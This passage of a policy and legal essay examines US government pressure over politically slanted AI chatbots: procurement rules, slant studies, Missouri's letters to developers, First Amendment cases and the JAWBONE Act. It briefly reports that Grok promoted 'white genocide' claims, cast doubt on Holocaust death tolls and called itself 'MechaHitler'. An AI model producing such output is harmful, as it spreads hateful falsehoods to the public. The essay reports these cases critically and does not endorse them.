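Hickok's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Her organisation and others complained to OMB that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, but agencies kept expanding their use of it. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before the memo, at 42 cents per agency. For contracts that predated the memo, agencies had to add the new terms only where practicable. This helps to explain the inaction but does not resolve the complaint about Grok's accuracy.

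### Measured slant and intent

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, published in May 2025 by political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, offers better evidence of political slant in LLMs than the three examples in the order. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models and collected more than 180,000 ratings of the answers from about 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a lean, though Republicans saw a larger one. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant.

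The study supports the administration's belief that the problem exists, at least for the models of early 2025. But it measured how answers looked to readers, not whether they were true. When the evidence favours one party's position, an accurate answer may look slanted, and an answer that took a middle position would be less truthful. The order's two principles can therefore conflict, and Trump did not say which takes priority.

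A measured slant does not show that a developer intended it, because training text and raters' preferences can produce a slant that nobody chose. Showing intent would require evidence such as the developer's instructions to raters, its system prompts or its internal messages. The order prohibits only intentional judgments, but a test that found a systematic slant could be enough to show a breach of the Energy Department's clause.

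After the order, two developers published their own tests for political bias. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors on roughly 500 questions. In November, Anthropic published a test that compares answers to paired prompts from opposing political sides. Both companies relied mainly on their own models to grade the answers, so independent results would be more convincing.

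### Can the government buy only "neutral" models?

Critics argue that the order is itself partisan. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in an article republished by Jewish World Review that it rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, called the order "clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination" in TechCrunch's *Trump’s ‘anti-woke AI’ order could reshape how US tech companies train*. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged companies to fight it as unconstitutional, according to *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*.

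A remark by David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, supports the critics. He said of the biases it targeted that "really DEI is the main one", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Defenders can point out that the second principle also bars partisan judgments of any kind, and that OMB, the Energy Department and GSA all left DEI out of their later wording. The written policy has become more neutral as it has moved from the president's order to the contracts.

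But the order could survive a legal challenge even if it favours a viewpoint. The government may hold and express opinions, and Rozenshtein argues that it may also prefer some viewpoints when it buys things for its own use. He relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. Clinics could still give that advice outside the funded project. A benefits chatbot speaks to the public on an agency's behalf, so the agency has a strong claim to decide what it says. In an analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, he concluded that the order was "likely constitutional".

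This argument has a limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the funded program. For AI companies, the corresponding question is whether the order changes only the product the government buys or also the one everyone else uses.

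Critics expect the order to change the models the public uses as well as those the government buys. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) noted that federal purchasing is large enough to affect the whole industry. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025), from a legal institute critical of the order, predicts that a student researching climate change would get much the same answers as a federal employee. Rozenshtein thinks this unlikely, because a company can easily give its government customers a different system prompt, while retraining the underlying model to remove particular ideas is difficult. He accepts that large effects on the public's models would strengthen a First Amendment challenge.

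His argument fits the order better than it fits the Energy Department's clause, which may require a vendor to retrain or otherwise adjust the model itself. Even so, a company might change its public model simply because maintaining two versions is expensive. A court would want to know whether officials had asked for the public model to change, whether a separate version was practical, and what the company would have done without the contract. It might also have to decide whether a developer's tuning is protected expression, a question *Moody* left open.

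A court would also look at how agencies used their discretion. If an agency dropped a chatbot for its answers on transgender health care but kept another that was just as slanted to the right, the vendor would have good evidence that "neutrality" was a pretext. The government's tolerance of Grok is weaker evidence unless an agency has punished a comparable left-leaning model.

The vagueness of the rules also matters, because a vendor that can't tell what they forbid may avoid whole subjects to be safe. Courts have disagreed about similar objections to Trump's earlier orders against DEI programmes. A federal judge in Maryland held in a *Memorandum Opinion* of February 2025 that some provisions were probably too vague and restricted speech because of its viewpoint, though an appeals court later let the government enforce them. In *National Urban League v. Trump*, another federal judge found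 that three nonprofits were unlikely to succeed with much the same claims. The government has a better argument here because it is setting terms for a product it will use itself, whereas the earlier orders dealt with the programmes of contractors and grant recipients.

That argument would not cover an official who used a contract to punish a company for what its public chatbot said. The Brennan Center raises the possibility that an offensive answer could spread online and prompt the administration to threaten the company's federal business. Such a threat would fall under *Vullo*, whatever the government's rights as a buyer. A vendor would have a much weaker case if its separate government chatbot had failed clearly defined tests. R Street supports most of the Action Plan and doubts that the order violates the First Amendment, but it worries that letting officials define ideological bias could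 set "a dangerous precedent" for later administrations.

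## Republican pressure on AI companies, judged by the same test

### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

On 9 July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the purchasing order, the office of Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to a question about Trump. Bailey relied on his power to enforce the state's consumer protection law.

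His evidence came from MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog. On 23 June it had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

Bailey's office misreported this result to Microsoft. In the letter to the company's chief executive, Bailey (2025) wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had ranked Trump last and that a fourth had refused, but Copilot was the one that refused. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, correctly named the three that had ranked Trump last but listed Copilot among those that gave "deeply misleading answers". Microsoft therefore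 had to explain a ranking that Copilot had not produced in the test Bailey cited.

The letter to Microsoft made four requests:

- whether the company had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people because of their politics
- whether it had reason to believe that they did so in practice
- all documents on using the AI system to suppress or obscure "any particular input" and so produce a curated response
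- all documents and communications explaining why the chatbot ranked Trump unfavourably, or put certain narratives about the nation's founding ahead of historical facts

The third request could cover almost everything a company has written about training its model, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out. Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" and told Microsoft to contact his office if it needed more than 30 days.

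Bailey's legal theory was consumer deception. The Missouri Merchandising Practices Act prohibits false advertising and misrepresentation, and he suspected that the companies were selling biased chatbots as neutral sources of fact. He might have had a case against a company that advertised neutrality while secretly training its model to disfavour Republicans. But Bailey quoted no advertisement in his letter to Microsoft, and a ranking of presidents is a judgement that depends on how much the person doing the ranking thinks each piece of evidence should count. Bailey pointed to Trump's moving the US embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's Jewish relatives. According to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbots had cited the word "shylock" and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who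 once dined with Trump.

MRC's researchers had a better complaint about Meta AI's reasoning. The chatbot ranked Biden first despite reporting that it had found no direct information about his stance, and it ranked Trump last partly because he had threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status over alleged antisemitism. The answer was badly argued, but that does not show that Meta deceived anyone.

Bailey also wrote that biased answers "may take your company out of the 'safe harbor'" that federal law gives to neutral publishers, a reference to Section 230. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, responded that this protection for what users post does not depend on neutrality. Even a neutral company can be liable for unlawful content it creates, and creating an opinion that Bailey dislikes is not unlawful.

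A threat can pressure a company even when the legal claim behind it is weak. Bailey's letters look coercive under the *Vullo* test because he had the authority to investigate and sue, referred to adverse consequences, and objected to a particular political opinion. In the press release, he promised to "aggressively push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general cannot use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a company's product speaks about Trump.

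The case for coercion is considerably stronger for Bailey's letters than for the Biden administration's testing agreements, because Bailey could take a developer to court, while NIST could not punish one. However, he asked for records and did not explicitly tell anyone to change an answer. How the companies took the letters is also unclear, since OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked.

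The matter seems to have ended quietly. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), reported that no lawsuit followed, and Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* lists no later step. Bailey has since left office. FIRE writes that the threat "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers, but it offers no evidence that OpenAI did so. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, suggested to Platformer that officials often don't send such letters mainly to win in court. Internal documents might embarrass a company, and an official can use them to publicly demand changes.

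### The charge of inconsistency

Bailey's office had brought *Missouri v. Biden*, the case that reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy*. In an opinion article, Kazaryan and Haek, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared the letters with the 2023 complaint that had Bailey's name at the top. That complaint accused federal officials of "using threats of adverse government action" to make platforms censor, and Kazaryan and Haek argued that Bailey was now trying to do the same thing. Brown and FIRE made much the same charge.

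Bailey had already said in the press release that the letters continued the lawsuit's work. In the letter to Microsoft, he wrote that Biden officials had suppressed speech partly through supposedly independent fact-checkers, and that chatbots were now "Factcheck 2.0". On this view, the companies are the censors, and an official who confronts them is protecting the public.

This answer does not rebut the charge, because Missouri's constitutional claim was that *the government* had coerced private companies, and Bailey offered no evidence that any official had influenced the rankings. The chatbots also had not removed or restricted anything Trump said. As Brown put it, the AI "simply generated speech of its own", which Bailey was trying to suppress.

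A better argument for Bailey would have been that he acted openly and under a statute, while Biden's aides sent private messages that weren't based on any law. Openness makes it easier for the public and the courts to judge what an official is doing. But acting under a real statute isn't a full defence, because the regulator in *Vullo* also had real laws to enforce.

His choice of targets also weakened the claim that he was simply protecting consumers. Bailey sent no letter to xAI, although Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler", as Platformer noted. He could explain the omission by saying that his subject was misleading answers about Trump and American history, not antisemitic chatbots in general, but that makes the letters look more like a defence of one politician. States can apply consumer law to AI without defending a politician. In the same week, according to Kelley Drye's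 *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, Massachusetts settled with a student loan company over allegations that included using AI models that could disadvantage certain communities. That case concerned access to loans and their terms, not political opinions.

Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, celebrated the end of the *Murthy* litigation in March 2026 as securing "a wall of separation between tech and state" (Missouri Attorney General, *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*). But the settlement restrains only federal officials and covers only social media, so it would not stop her office from sending the same letters again.

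### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered an arrangement that closely resembles the voluntary testing House Republicans had called coercion in disguise. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cybersecurity capabilities. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

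The House staff had argued that a company can't freely refuse officials who have power over it. If that applied to NIST in 2024, it applies at least as much to a framework run by the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Under *Vullo*, however, neither arrangement is coercive unless an official conveys a threat, and the text of the June order contains no threat.

The best reason to treat the Biden commitments and the June order differently is their purpose. A model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whatever its answers about politics, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and government systems. The Biden commitments also covered bias, and officials who define bias can influence what a model says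 about contested subjects. The bias pledge is therefore more worrying than the June order. Purpose is a much weaker reason to treat the order differently from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. A critic could consistently accept security testing under both presidents and object to federal demands about bias under both.

Some Republicans objected to the plan for reasons other than censorship. Trump refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May and cancelled an event with technology executives. He told reporters that he did not want to hold back the American lead over China, PBS reported. He reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, which called the final version "a workable starting point". House Judiciary Republicans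 do not appear to have publicly described the new review as coercion.

Developers had also recently seen what could happen to a company that refused the administration. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company" on his social media site. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label it a supply-chain risk and wrote of the "ideological whims" of Big Tech. Officials thus described limits on military use in the language of the "woke AI" dispute. The government is free to choose another supplier, but in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures and found that punishing Anthropic for making the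 disagreement public was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the company's separate challenge.

### The JAWBONE Act

Some Republicans have criticised pressure from their own side. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned broadcasters to act over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel or face "additional work" from his agency. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called this "dangerous as hell", according to Calvert's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026). On 11 June 2026, Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill against jawboning by federal officials. Cruz blamed the Biden administration's dealings with technology companies, while Wyden mentioned threats against late-night shows,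 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026).

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would prohibit federal agencies and employees from coercing broadcasters, online services or AI providers into changing lawful speech. For AI, that includes adding, altering or removing information that a system generates, so the bill would cover a chatbot's answers as well as users' posts. An official would break the law by trying to coerce a company, even if the company refused. Coercion would include implying that an unfavourable action is possible. Courts would consider several of the *Vullo* factors and others, such as whether the official made the request in private, said that it had no legal force, or led the company to act against its own policies.

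Under the JAWBONE bill, anyone harmed by a violation could sue for compensation, legal costs and a court order, but not for punitive damages. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. The sponsors explain in the Senate Commerce Committee's *JAWBONE One Pager* (2026) that plaintiffs can currently get only an injunction, which may be useless once the official has left office, and that secrecy makes coercion hard to prove. The bill would therefore let judges allow about a month of limited evidence-gathering before deciding whether to dismiss a case. That could have helped the *Murthy* plaintiffs, although Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of standing.

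The bill would not have applied to Bailey, because it covers only federal officials. As an attorney general, he could have used it to sue the federal government on behalf of Missourians. The prohibition also does not mention members of Congress such as Jordan. It exempts instructions about an agency's own use of an AI system, so an agency could still demand a politically neutral chatbot for its own work, but it could not threaten the developer over what a public chatbot says. Another exception allows lawful investigations that do not violate the First Amendment. The government would have to prove that an exception applies.

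The bill has two weak points on AI. It protects only expression that the First Amendment covers, so it would do little for chatbots if courts decided that their answers are not protected speech. FIRE has argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against a chatbot company, that chatbot answers are protected. The bill also expressly covers pressure on an online service to change its moderation policy, but has no matching clause for policies on how an AI model behaves, so a plaintiff might have to show that officials who demanded a new policy were trying to alter the model's answers.

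Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had earlier proposed a broader ban that would stop officials from encouraging or asking a platform to censor speech. His proposal is closer to the House staff's view that government influence is enough to violate the First Amendment. Cruz and Wyden's bill instead targets coercion and leaves officials free to argue with a company. The American Civil Liberties Union and FIRE support the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026). Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) called some of the premises behind the bill "silly and nonsensical" but judged its text "not bad".

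The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 16 September, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026). If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Disclosing officials' contacts with AI companies

FIRE had earlier proposed a more modest remedy, the Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act. It would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services about moderating content, and FIRE counts chatbots among those services. The public could see what an official had asked for without anyone having to prove a threat, but people whose speech was harmed would get no compensation.

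Cruz and Wyden include a similar disclosure rule in their bill and explicitly name AI providers. Agencies would submit their communications to a White House office, which would publish summaries on a public site and identify requests to change or remove content. Companies could also file complaints through the site. Classified material would be exempt, so the site might reveal little about the NSA's reviews of new models.

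Disclosure would help most with private requests, such as the Biden White House's emails to Facebook or any request officials made during testing to change a model. It would have added little in Bailey's case, because he published his letters himself. FIRE also suggests similar state laws, which could reveal requests that officials like him don't publicize, but a company facing an open threat would still need a court to stop it.
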